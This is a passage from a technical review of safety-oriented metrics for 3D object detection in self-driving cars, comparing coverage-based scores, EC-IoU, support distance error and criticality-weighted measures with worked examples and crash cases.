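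The loophole exists because the truck's closest point and its two visible corners all lie on one straight edge. *Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids that arrangement by comparing the three corners nearest the ego vehicle, which span two adjacent sides, on the grounds that two corners on a single edge can't reveal a heading error. The numeric score of Liao and colleagues also compares the outer corners and would penalize this box, so the loophole is mainly in the pass-or-fail version.

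A good detector should seldom make an error as bad as 30 degrees on a truck directly ahead. But the claim was about logic, so even a rare error matters, and a tester who wants a guarantee should check the distance in every direction where the object is visible. For two upright boxes, this isn't much harder than checking for crossings.

### What the requirement takes for granted

Liao and colleagues assume that the ground truth is perfect, with no labelling errors or sensor failures. They also assume that there are as many predictions as objects, so they do not consider missed objects.

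Treating the ego vehicle as a point makes the promise that the planner reacts "at least as safely" much weaker for steering than for braking. From a single point, a box 1 m wide at 10 m exactly hides a car 2 m wide at 20 m, and it can pass all three conditions. But a real vehicle is about 2 m wide, and the true car is visible beside the box from its front left corner. If the planner brakes, no harm follows, because the box is nearer than the car. If it steers around the box with half a metre of clearance, it passes the real car with no clearance at all.

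The formulas also assume that the object is in front of the camera. Liao and colleagues note that the same idea applies to sensors facing other directions, which together could cover the vehicle's full surroundings. A long truck alongside is still difficult to handle because some of its corners are ahead of a forward camera and some are behind it. The projection divides by forward distance, which passes through zero between those corners.

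The requirement does not depend on an object's class, so a cyclist labelled as a car passes if the box is right. Liao and colleagues argue that the vehicle should avoid hitting anything and that no object should count for more than another, though they allow for class weights. This is reasonable as a rule about boxes, but other parts of the car use the class to predict where an object will go next. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed what can happen when the system keeps changing an object's class.

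On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier tracking history to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in her lane would keep travelling along it. As a result, it repeatedly predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, although she was walking into it.

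The car was travelling at 45 mph and was 74 m from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact. With the reaction time and braking used in the earlier example, it could have stopped in about 43 m. The system recognised that the pedestrian was fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for a second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down. The NTSB describes failures of classification, prediction and supervision, but no misplaced bounding box. A detector could have met the requirement in every frame of the approach without preventing the crash.

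### From single frames to motion

The requirement applies to each frame separately, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. It is too strict when a detector misplaces an object in one frame of several, because the tracker may still estimate the object's position correctly. It is too lenient when detections that seem safe in each of two frames give the wrong speed when combined. In their example, the detector places an object too near in two consecutive frames. If the tracker and trajectory predictor derive a bad motion model from these detections, the car can still plan an unsafe path and crash a frame later.

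Even a perfectly steady error can do this. Suppose a detector places every object 10% too near. All its boxes can pass. The car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s and is 30 m away, so the detector reports 27 m. If the tracker works out speed from successive positions, it sees the gap shrink at only 13.5 m/s, because 10% of each metre goes missing. To avoid hitting an obstacle at distance $d$ with closing speed $v$, the car has to brake at $v^2/2d$. The true and estimated values are

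$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 30} = 3.75\ \text{m/s}^2, \qquad \frac{13.5^2}{2 \times 27} \approx 3.38\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The planner would calculate that it could brake 10% more gently than it must, even though every box errs in the direction that is safe under the requirement. A constant error of 2 m doesn't have this effect, because it cancels when the tracker subtracts one position from the next. Radar can also measure speed directly, which would remove much of the problem. But "nearer is safer" applies to position and doesn't automatically apply to speed.

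A box can also meet the requirement with the wrong heading. A box 5 m square around a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide contains the car whichever way the car points, so it can pass with any heading. Kaul and colleagues call heading errors critical for tracking and for forecasting motion. A trajectory predictor that relied on the heading of such a box might predict that a car driving straight ahead will move into the next lane.

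Two minor collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars show how much can depend on predicting another vehicle's motion. Waymo (2024) reports that one of its cars made contact with a pickup that a tow truck was pulling at an angle, and that a second car did the same a few minutes later. Neither car carried riders, and nobody was hurt. The company found that its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the two trucks were oriented differently. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, adds that the pickup was persistently out of line with the tow truck. Neither account mentions a box that was too far away or too small. Waymo began sending its fleet a software fix on 20 December 2023.

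Liao and colleagues left tracking and prediction out of the 2022 paper and suggested separate safety requirements for them. In 2026, they still listed time to collision, road geometry and the intentions of other road users as things to add. Adding time to collision would change the priorities considerably. The requirement currently applies the same test to a truck 20 m ahead that is pulling away and an oncoming car 40 m away, although overestimating the distance by 2 m matters far more for the oncoming car.

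## From pass or fail to a score

The three conditions give only a yes or a no, so they are little help in comparing detectors. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) turned them into a measure in *Safety Metrics and Losses for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, another version of their preprint. The measure is 1 if every box meets the conditions and 0 otherwise. A detector that puts one box in a thousand 1 cm too far away gets the same 0 as one that puts every box 5 m too far away. Every detector would probably get 0 on a real dataset.

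The share of boxes that pass doesn't reflect how far off the failing boxes are. A detector that always places objects 1 cm too far away gets 0%, while one that is exact half the time and 5 m too far away the other half gets 50%, even though only the second would make the car in the braking example hit anything. Liao and colleagues therefore wanted a score that is 1 for a safe box and falls gradually as the box gets worse.

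### How much of the object the box hides

For the perspective view, they replaced the enclosure condition with intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the share of the object's rectangle in the image that the predicted rectangle covers:

$$\mathrm{IoGT}(P^{PV}, G^{PV}) = \frac{\mathrm{Area}(P^{PV} \cap G^{PV})}{\mathrm{Area}(G^{PV})}.$$

IoGT differs from IoU only in the denominator, which leaves out the part of the prediction that extends beyond the object. For a car 20 m away, box A places it 1 m too near and box B places it 1 m too far away. In the image, A has an IoU of $(19/20)^2 \approx 0.903$ and B has an IoU of $(20/21)^2 \approx 0.907$, so the dangerous box, B, scores slightly higher. Under IoGT, A scores 1 because it covers the whole car, while B still scores 0.907.

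### How far away the box is

IoGT can't detect a box that is too far away but big enough to hide the object anyway. The second factor, the average distance ratio (ADR), deals with this in the bird's-eye view. It compares three points of the prediction with the same three points of the object: the closest point $c$, and the leftmost and rightmost corners visible from the ego vehicle, $l$ and $r$. For each point, the tester divides the true distance by the predicted distance and caps the result at 1. ADR is the geometric mean of the three ratios, which is the cube root of their product:

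$$\mathrm{ADR} = \left(\prod_{i \in \{c,\,l,\,r\}} \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert v_G^i \rVert}{\lVert v_P^i \rVert}\right)\right)^{1/3}.$$

This is the 2024 formula. The 2026 paper has "max" in place of "min", which must be a misprint. According to the same paper, ADR levels off at 1 when all three points are near enough. With "max", A would get 1.05 and B would get 1, so the formula would reward underestimates and ignore overestimates.

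### Multiplying the two

The USC score of a matched box is the product:

$$\mathrm{USC} = \mathrm{IoGT} \times \mathrm{ADR}.$$

A gets $1 \times 1 = 1$, and B gets $0.907 \times 0.952 \approx 0.86$. The table adds other boxes for the same car, which is 2 m wide.

| Box | IoGT | ADR | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 m too near | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, 1 m too far | 0.907 | 0.952 | 0.86 |
| 1 m too far, but just large enough to hide the car | 1 | 0.952 | 0.95 |
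| 20 m too far, but large enough to hide the car | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 m too near, with 0.6 m of the car's width uncovered | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

For a car straight ahead, overestimating the distance makes the box too narrow and too short in the image, and it also lowers the ratio of true to predicted distance. The score is therefore roughly that ratio cubed. A 5% overestimate scores about 0.86, whether the error is 0.5 m at 10 m or 2.5 m at 50 m. Tolerating larger errors at longer distances seems sensible, since the car usually has more time to correct them.

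Sideways errors lower the score much more per metre than distance errors do. Leaving 0.6 m of the car uncovered lowers it as much as placing the whole box 2.5 m too far away. This equivalence follows from multiplying the two factors; Liao and colleagues don't derive it from what a planner would do.

The score also does not mark the point at which an error becomes dangerous. In the braking example, the car stops in time if the overestimate is below 0.75 m. At the moment the planner reacts, an overestimate of 0.5 m scores 0.95, and one of 2 m, which leads to a collision at 3.9 m/s, scores 0.79. Collisions begin at a score of about 0.92, but the score does not change abruptly there. This threshold would be different at another speed or with another buffer, so no fixed value of USC separates safe boxes from unsafe ones.

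The 2022 score was stricter. It averaged the ratio for the closest corner with the IoGT in the bird's-eye view, then combined the result with the IoGT in the image by averaging or multiplying. Liao and colleagues used bird's-eye IoGT to save computation, but this required the box to cover the object's whole footprint. A covers only 3.5 m of the car's 4.5 m, so the multiplied version gave it 0.89, even though A meets the requirement. Comparing three points instead removes that penalty.

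### Where the score stops distinguishing

Once a box hides the object and all three of its points are near enough, its score saturates at 1, the maximum. A scores 1, and so does the same box moved 10 m nearer. Liao and colleagues accepted this from the start, writing in 2022 that there is no notion of "safer" among safe predictions, though some may be more accurate than others. In 2026, they called it a limitation, because the score may no longer distinguish between predictions. Saturation also limits the use of IoGT in training, because the score provides no signal for improving a box that already scores 1, and a detector can score well by placing everything too near.

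For boxes with a wrong heading, the score behaves less smoothly than its formula suggests. Take the 10 m truck straight ahead with its rear doors at 20 m, and turn its box about its centre:

| Heading error | IoGT | ADR | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8° | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3° | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 10° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

At a heading error of 2.8 degrees, the leftmost corner of the box is at its rear, 20 m away. By 3 degrees, the box's left side is visible and the leftmost corner is at the front, 30 m away. ADR compares that corner with the truck's rear corner, so the score drops abruptly. At 10 degrees, the box looks wide enough to hide the truck, and the score recovers. Reducing the heading error from 10 degrees to 3 would therefore lower the score.

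The truck box from the previous section, which has a 30-degree heading error, passes the 2026 conditions. It scores about 0.89 because its leftmost corner is 28 m away.

### From boxes to detectors

To score a whole detector, the tester averages USC over the matched boxes of each class and then over the classes. With $M_c$ as the set of matched pairs in class $c$,

$$\mathrm{mAUSC} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \frac{1}{|M_c|} \sum_{(P,G) \in M_c} \mathrm{USC}(P, G).$$

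This says nothing about missed objects or ghosts, so Liao and colleagues average it with the nuScenes Detection Score:

$$\mathrm{NDS\text{-}USC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{NDS} + \mathrm{mAUSC}).$$

Half of NDS is mAP, so mAP makes up a quarter of the combined score. The five nuScenes errors make up 5% each, and mAUSC makes up half.

The only part of the score that counts misses has a weight of a quarter, which is not much. We can see the effect with the three imaginary detectors from the earlier comparison of NDS scores, assuming that every object is like the car at 20 m.

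| Detector | NDS | mAUSC | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds everything, always 1 m too near | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| finds everything, always 1 m too far | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| misses half of all objects, otherwise perfect | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

NDS-USC gives different scores to the first two detectors, but it ranks the one that misses half of all objects above both. A planner would surely do better with the detector that finds every object and places each one a metre too near. Anyone using NDS-USC to choose a detector should also check how many objects it misses.

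### What the score showed on existing detectors

In 2022 experiments, Liao and colleagues found that lidar detectors were safer than camera detectors, as most people would expect. The detectors' scores differed more under the multiplied version of the score than under mAP or NDS.

The 2024 paper tests four detectors on nuScenes objects within 20 m: FCOS3D and PGD, which use cameras, and SSN and CenterPoint, which use lidar. PGD extends FCOS3D by estimating how uncertain each depth is and using the geometric relations between objects to refine it. PGD is more accurate than FCOS3D by the usual measures. Over the full nuScenes range, *MonoDTR* (2022) lists PGD at 31.7% mAP and 39.3% NDS, and FCOS3D at 29.8% and 37.7%. PGD also led on both scores in the near-range test, but its mAUSC for objects within 10 m was lower than that of FCOS3D.

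A more accurate detector can score lower if it overestimates distance more often. At 10 m, a box 1 m too near scores 1, while a box 0.3 m too far scores 0.92. PGD's refined depths may have had smaller errors but overestimated distance more often, though PGD could also have left more of the nearby objects uncovered at the sides. The average USC isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

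The 2026 benchmark covers nine detectors. It adds two newer camera models, DETR3D and PETR; the lidar model PointPillars; and two forms of BEVFusion, one using only lidar and one combining lidar with cameras. Liao and colleagues report that PGD and BEVFusion do well on the usual scores but look weaker on mAUSC. The result is more interesting for BEVFusion, because a developer who can afford both sensors would expect combining them to be the safe choice.

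"Weaker" is relative, however. Liao and colleagues later gave PGD and PETR the same extra training with a loss that favours coverage of an object's near side, and they published the scores:

| Detector | NDS | mAUSC | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.9% | 0.817 | 65.3% |
| PETR | 52.4% | 0.770 | 64.7% |

PETR leads by 3.5 points on NDS but trails by 0.6 on NDS-USC. So the ranking depends on the score, but on NDS-USC the detector that Liao and colleagues single out as weak on mAUSC is ahead of PETR, which is newer and more accurate. These figures aren't comparable with full-range results. Before the extra training, PGD had an mAP of 46.9%, far above the 31.7% in *MonoDTR*, probably because the 2026 tests also left out distant objects.

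### Are cameras nearly as safe as lidar?

Camera detectors perform much worse than lidar detectors on IoU and translation error. The gap is much smaller on mAUSC, both in the 2024 tests and in the 2026 benchmark. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the design of the score, which should not heavily penalize boxes that are too big or too near because these errors are less critical for safety.

That is a fair explanation for part of the effect. *Boosting Monocular 3D Object Detection with Object-Centric Auxiliary Depth Supervision* (2022) found that the position errors of single-camera detectors lie mainly along the line of sight. If half of these errors put the object too near, USC does not count that half.

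A simple calculation suggests that most of the narrowing has another cause. Suppose a camera detector's position for the car at 20 m is off by 1 m and a lidar detector's is off by 0.1 m, with no other errors.

| Measure | Camera | Lidar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.636 | 0.957 | 0.32 |
| USC, all errors too far | 0.864 | 0.985 | 0.12 |
| USC, half too near and half too far | 0.932 | 0.993 | 0.06 |

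The gap shrinks mainly because the two scores use different scales. IoU measures the error against the car's length of 4.5 m, while USC measures it against the distance of 20 m. This alone would shrink the gap from 0.32 to 0.12 if every error were an overestimate. Ignoring underestimates shrinks it further, to 0.06. Yet in the braking example, a car with the 0.1 m overestimate stops in time and one with the 1 m overestimate collides, although their USC scores differ by only 0.12.

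Matching narrows the range of scores further. If mAUSC uses the same 2 m matching as the nuScenes error measures, a box whose only error is being too far away can't score below about 0.75 for a car at 20 m, or 0.58 at 10 m. Larger overestimates would lower mAP but be left out of mAUSC. This would favour cameras, which make more such errors. *Boosting Monocular 3D Object Detection* notes that single-camera detectors often give high confidence to clearly visible objects whose distance they have badly misjudged.

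Tolerating depth errors can close the gap between camera and lidar detectors, even when the metric doesn't consider safety. *LET-3D-AP* allows for both overestimated and underestimated depth. For vehicles within 30 m, the camera detector BEVFormer had an ordinary AP of 79.7%, against 88.2% for the lidar detector PointPillars. With a 10% depth tolerance, BEVFormer was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 88.5%. Beyond 50 m, BEVFormer's ordinary AP was 20.5%, against 58.4% for PointPillars. Because the gap is wider at long range, cameras also look better in any test that stops at 20 m.

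In *EC-IoU*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) scored the same four detectors with a version of IoU that gives more weight to the near parts of an object and reaches 1 only for a perfect box. Each figure below is the average score of the two detectors of one kind.

| Class | IoU, lidar | IoU, camera | EC-IoU, lidar | EC-IoU, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Truck | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
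| Pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

Giving more weight to the near side narrowed the gap for cars, widened it for trucks and barely changed it for pedestrians. The average gap across the three classes stayed at about 0.17. EC-IoU still penalizes a box for being too near, so it probably overstates how unsafe the cameras are. But if the cameras' errors were mostly harmless, a score that favours near boxes should have narrowed the gap more.

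The smaller gap in mAUSC therefore comes mostly from how the score is calculated, and it doesn't show that cameras are nearly as safe as lidar. Testing that would require keeping the sign of each distance error and reporting how often and by how many metres each detector overestimates distance, including for boxes too far off to match.

Some camera methods may well underestimate distance, which is the safer error. A common way to get depth from one image is to divide an object's real height by its height in the picture. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) shows that this gives the distance to the object's visible front surface, which detectors then use as the distance to its centre. The car at 20 m would be placed 2.25 m too near, and a 12 m bus 6 m too near. The paper corrects the formula, and the resulting detector gained 1.44 points of AP on KITTI. The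 same correction could worsen a detector's USC score, because without the bias towards nearer distances, more boxes will be placed behind the object.

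## Other ways to measure errors that endanger the vehicle

Deng, Qi and colleagues at Waymo and Google Research defined Support Distance Error (SDE) in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* in 2021, a year before the coverage rule appeared. SDE is a distance error that can keep its sign. It is measured in metres from the vehicle's path, so a planner can use it directly, whereas the coverage rule treats the ego vehicle as a point and is based on what is visible from there.

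### Distance from the path

The tester draws two lines through the centre of the ego vehicle, one along its heading and one across it. An object's lateral distance is the shortest distance from any point on its boundary to the first line, and it determines how much room the car has to pass. The longitudinal distance is the shortest distance to the second line, and it determines when the car has to brake. If a line runs through the object, that distance is zero. For a predicted boundary $B$ and the true boundary $B_{gt}$,

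$$\mathrm{SD}_k(B) = \min_{p \in B} d(p, l_k), \qquad \mathrm{SDE}_k = \mathrm{SD}_k(B_{gt}) - \mathrm{SD}_k(B), \qquad k \in \{\text{lat}, \text{lon}\}.$$

The error is positive when the predicted boundary extends beyond the object and negative when it leaves part of the object uncovered. For the car at 20 m, box A (1 m too near) has a longitudinal error of +1 m, and box B (1 m too far) has an error of −1 m.

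By default, however, SDE is the larger of the two absolute values, so A and B both get 1 m. Deng and colleagues penalize A because a protruding box can make the planner brake suddenly, and the car behind may then hit the ego vehicle. The supplement to *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* suggests that testers could set different limits for positive and negative errors. It also plots the signed errors of PV-RCNN, a lidar detector, and finds that the detector's boxes tend to be too large. According to the caption, the plotted value is the maximum of the lateral and longitudinal errors. Taken literally, that would hide a negative error whenever the other error was positive, so the plot is weak evidence that the detector errs on the safe side.

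SDE can also be computed for a later moment. The tester moves the predicted boundary along with the object's true motion and measures from where the ego vehicle will be $t$ seconds later. This catches errors that the coverage rule allows. In an earlier example, a box covered only the first 3.9 m of a 12 m truck straight ahead, and it passed because the rest of the truck was hidden. If the ego vehicle overtakes and draws level with the truck's front bumper, the true longitudinal distance is zero, but the box ends 8.1 m back, so the error is −8.1 m.

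### What a box can't describe

Deng and colleagues collected the lidar points that each object returned over all the frames in which it was observed, and measured errors against those points rather than against the annotated boxes. Even the annotated boxes had an error by this measure, because real vehicles have rounded corners. The table gives the mean SDE in centimetres for PV-RCNN's boxes, for the annotated boxes, and for the contours that a small neural network called StarPoly drew from each set of boxes.

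| Distance | Detector's boxes | Contours from them | Annotated boxes | Contours from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 10.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 5–10 m | 10.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 10–20 m | 14.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| 20–40 m | 20.7 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

Within 5 m, a detector that reproduced the annotations perfectly would still have more than half of PV-RCNN's error. (The paper's text gives 8.6 cm for the contours in that range, which is the table's figure for 10–20 m.)

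StarPoly replaces the box with a polygon of 256 corners around the whole object, including the parts out of sight. Its training rewards polygons that contain all the object's points, fit closely to the visible ones and stay small. The first aim resembles coverage, but the coverage rule doesn't limit size as the last aim does. Deng and colleagues also tried wrapping an outline around the visible lidar points. This outline was better than the detector's boxes within 10 m but worse at longer range, where there are fewer points and other objects block the view.

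Rounded corners matter less for the coverage rule. A box around a rounded car extends past the car at the corners, which mostly just reduces the planner's room to manoeuvre.

To test whether SDE reflects danger better than IoU, Deng and colleagues enlarged the ego vehicle's outline by 80% and looked for objects that overlapped it. They compared cases where the true shape and the detector's box both overlapped the outline with cases where only one did. The mean IoU was practically the same for both groups (0.903 and 0.904), but the mean SDE was 11.4 cm when both overlapped and 16.2 cm when only one did. An overlap with an enlarged outline isn't a crash, however, and the second group mixes false alarms with missed overlaps.

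The researchers then defined a version of average precision (AP) that uses SDE, counting a box as correct if its error is below 20 cm and giving nearby objects much more weight. PointPillars had the lowest ordinary AP of the four lidar detectors, 0.720 against 0.797 for PV-RCNN, but scored slightly higher than PV-RCNN on the new measure, 0.817 against 0.808. The change in order came from the distance error, since the detectors stayed in their original order when the researchers kept IoU and added only the weighting.

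### A half-metre limit in one direction

Planning-aware average precision (P-AP), from Tanaka and colleagues at TIER IV, takes into account whether a detector overestimates or underestimates distance. The tester first removes occluded objects, on the grounds that they often hardly affect planning. If the predicted distance to the nearest surface of a remaining object exceeds the true distance by more than 0.5 m, the clearance that the planner is assumed to keep, the box doesn't match and the object counts as missed.

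Boxes that survive this test still have to be accurate. The tester averages the displacement of the four corners as seen from above and compares it with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m. Tanaka and colleagues give three cases:

| | Case (a) | Case (b) | Case (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the nearest surface, $d_e$ | +0.25 m | +0.75 m | −0.75 m |
| Does it match? | yes | no | yes |
| P-mAP | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |

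Case (c) loses a quarter of its score because a displacement of 0.75 m fails the tightest threshold. A box 0.25 m too far away therefore scores higher than one 0.75 m too near, although the coverage rule would fail the first and could pass the second. Tanaka and colleagues' choice is defensible if the planner really keeps half a metre clear, because that clearance is larger than the 0.25 m error. But the limit is then valid only for that planner, and the score changes abruptly there. A box 0.49 m too far away can get the full score, while one 0.51 m too far away gets zero.

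Using corners also weights rotation errors by their effect. For the same 30-degree heading error, a large vehicle scores 0 and a bicycle scores 0.75.

On nuScenes, the order of the detectors changed considerably:

| Detector | Sensors | mAP | P-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | camera and lidar | 68.4 | 26.0 |
| TransFusion-L | lidar | 64.3 | 27.0 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 56.3 | 36.9 |
| BEVFormer | camera | 41.7 | 18.4 |
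| PointPillars | lidar | 39.0 | 8.4 |

BEVFusion also looked weaker on mAUSC than on the usual scores, so two differently built measures give similar results for it. The table doesn't show how much of each drop comes from overestimated distances, because P-mAP also penalizes wrong sizes and angles, and its loosest threshold is 2 m instead of 4 m. PointPillars comes last here, although it did well at short range under SDE. The two tests used different datasets, so a developer shouldn't conclude much about PointPillars from either one alone.

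### More weight on the near side

EC-IoU, which Liao and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes IoU itself. On the ground plane, each point of the true object gets a weight that compares its distance $d$ from the ego vehicle with the distance $d_c$ of the object's centre:

$$\omega = \left(\frac{d_c}{d}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Points nearer than the centre have weights above 1, and farther points have weights below 1. A larger exponent $\alpha$ increases the difference. With $\alpha = 0$, every point weighs 1 and the result is ordinary IoU. For the car at 20 m, $\alpha = 2$ gives the middle of the rear face a weight of 1.24 and the middle of the front face a weight of 0.82. With $\alpha = 4$, these become 1.53 and 0.68.

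The tester adds up the weights over the overlap and over the whole object. Writing $W$ for a weighted area,

$$\text{EC-IoU}(P, G) = \frac{W(P \cap G)}{W(G) + \mathrm{Area}(P) - \mathrm{Area}(P \cap G)}.$$

The last two terms measure the part of the prediction outside the object, so a detector can't score well by predicting huge boxes. Only a perfect box scores 1, unlike with USC, which reaches its maximum once a box is safe. The weighted areas have no simple formula, so Liao and colleagues approximate each one by multiplying its ordinary area by the geometric mean of the weights at its corners.

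For A and B, whose IoU is 0.64, exact weighting gives:

| | A, 1 m too near | B, 1 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 2$, car at 20 m | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| $\alpha = 4$, car at 20 m | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| $\alpha = 4$, car at 50 m | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The effect weakens with distance, because the near and far ends of a distant car are almost equally far away. Liao and colleagues prove this and consider it desirable, since nearby objects need more care.

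They also prove that, of two boxes with the same size and IoU, the one with the higher EC-IoU covers the more heavily weighted part of the object. This does not imply their further conclusion that the distances to the points it covers add up to less. For example, suppose one box covers the left half of a car along its full length, and another covers the middle half of the length at full width. Each has an IoU of 0.5. The first has the higher EC-IoU, even if the second is moved a few centimetres nearer so that its points are closer on average. The first also leaves half of the car's rear face uncovered.

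### One car and three boxes

Other measures share EC-IoU's weakness with uncovered sides. The table compares A and B with a third box from the earlier USC example, which starts 0.1 m in front of the car but leaves out 0.6 m of the car's width.

| Measure | A, 1 m too near | B, 1 m too far | 0.6 m of width uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDE at the current moment | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.1 m |
| P-AP, this box alone | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
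| EC-IoU, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| USC | 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The third box scores best on the other three measures and worst on USC. With a limit of 20 cm, SDE would accept only this box. The line along the vehicle's heading runs through both the car and the box, so the lateral distance is zero for both and the missing strip has no effect. P-AP gives the box a full score because its nearest surface isn't too far away and its corners are only 0.35 m off on average.

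The third box is harmless if the ego vehicle brakes, but if the vehicle steers around the box on the uncovered side with half a metre of clearance, it hits the car. SDE computed for a later moment could reveal this, but only if the chosen path passes on that side. By default, Deng and colleagues use the path that the recording vehicle drove, and its driver could see the whole car. USC is therefore better at detecting uncovered sides, though it gives A a perfect score however much unnecessary braking a box like that would cause.

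### Roadside sensors that pull the boxes away

In 2026, Liao and colleagues used EC-IoU to evaluate detectors that combine data from sensors on the vehicle and at the roadside, using the TUMTraf intersection benchmark. The vehicle had a forward camera and a lidar, and the roadside had several cameras and another lidar. The CoopDet3D detector computes one bird's-eye map of features from the vehicle's sensors and another from the roadside sensors, then merges them by taking the larger value at each position.

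The original benchmark scores detections from a roadside camera's viewpoint, but Liao and colleagues kept only objects that were within the ego vehicle's camera view and not fully hidden from it. They raised the IoU threshold for cars to 0.7 and set it at 0.5 for bicycles and 0.3 for pedestrians. They then replaced IoU with EC-IoU in the matching without changing the thresholds.

| Sensors | Ego-view mAP with IoU | Ego-view mAP with EC-IoU | Change |
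|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, camera | 28.56 | 30.98 | +2.42 |
| Vehicle, lidar | 56.98 | 55.09 | −1.89 |
| Vehicle, both | 61.92 | 60.94 | −0.98 |
| Cooperative, camera | 54.11 | 43.33 | −10.78 |
| Cooperative, lidar | 67.49 | 55.76 | −11.73 |
| Cooperative, both | 71.11 | 68.44 | −2.67 |

With lidar alone, cooperation raised the score by 10.51 points under IoU but only 0.67 under EC-IoU. Liao and colleagues infer that cooperation introduces a small bias they call "box-pulling", in which the merged detector tends to place objects slightly farther from the ego vehicle than they are. In one scene they show, the cooperative lidar model removes several ghost objects but places the vehicle ahead slightly too far away. They still conclude that cooperation helps, because every cooperative model scores higher than its vehicle-only counterpart.

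Box-pulling is a plausible explanation, but these scores are indirect evidence for it. For a car at 20 m, an IoU threshold of 0.7 allows an otherwise perfect box to be 0.79 m too near or too far. EC-IoU with $\alpha = 2$ allows it to be 0.88 m too near or 0.72 m too far. For a car at 5 m, the EC-IoU limit on the far side is 0.58 m. The two rules give different results only for boxes close to the threshold, so the cooperative lidar model's drop of nearly 12 points suggests that many of its boxes were in that range. Because mAP averages over classes, a few objects in a rare class could also account for much of the drop. The mean signed distance error for each model would settle whether box-pulling is the cause.

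Cooperation doesn't have to cause the bias. The model that used both cameras and lidar lost less than 3 points. The bias is a greater concern for a developer who can add only roadside lidar.

### Giving dangerous objects more weight

The measures so far mainly assess how well a box fits its object, but others start with how much each object matters. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) describe a score they first presented in 2020. They predict the positions of the ego vehicle and every real object for slightly longer than the vehicle needs to brake to a stop. If an undetected object comes closer than the safe distance at any point, they estimate the impact speed and multiply the frame's score by a penalty factor. The factor is 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5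 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

In their example from KITTI, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports no ghosts, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist, and the safety score is 0. (They had raised the speeds in the recording so that a collision would follow.)

Their score also includes coverage. For each detected object, they compute the share of the true box that the prediction covers, the same ratio as IoGT, and turn it into a coverage score $x$. They multiply the IoU by $x$ for an object right beside the ego vehicle and by $(1 + x)/2$ for one at the edge of the range, so the penalty for poor coverage is twice as large beside the vehicle as at the edge. The formula also has a branch for oversized boxes, but the covered share can't exceed 1, so as written that branch never applies.

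On KITTI images, the detector Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). On a simulated country road, the detector RRC had a recall of only 0.14, yet its safety score was 0.79, near the top of the "very good" band. The scene contained just two objects, one of them too far away to matter. That score may be right for the scene, but it is weak evidence about whether RRC is a good detector.

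In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight every object instead of only the missed ones. They assume that the object and the ego vehicle keep their current velocities, and calculate the current distance, the closest distance at which the two will pass, and the time until then. Each value $x$ gives a criticality that falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ approaches a chosen maximum $Z$:

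$$\kappa_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{x_i^2}{Z_i^2}\right), \qquad \kappa = 1 - (1 - \kappa_d)(1 - \kappa_r)(1 - \kappa_t).$$

In one of their settings, with maxima of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s, a truck 20 m ahead that is pulling away scores 0.56, all of it from its current distance. A car 40 m away in the opposite lane, closing at 30 m/s, scores almost exactly 1.

These weights replace the simple counts in precision and recall. The weighted recall divides the criticality of the detected objects, calculated from their predicted positions and speeds, by the true criticality of all objects, so overestimating an object's distance can lower the score. But for an obstacle straight ahead, the passing distance is zero and the criticality is 1 however far away the detector places it. Distance errors matter most for these obstacles, yet they don't affect the score as long as the predicted box still matches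 the object.

The newest of these measures is by Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*. They criticise the score of Volk and colleagues for counting detection time and collisions separately although the two are closely correlated. Their object score multiplies criticality $C$, which depends mainly on the time to collision, by the severity $I$ of the collision that a miss could cause. A time to collision of 1 s gives a criticality of 0.99, 2.5 s gives 0.5 and 4 s gives 0.01. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. With $w = C \cdot I$ for each object and $c$ for its criticality,

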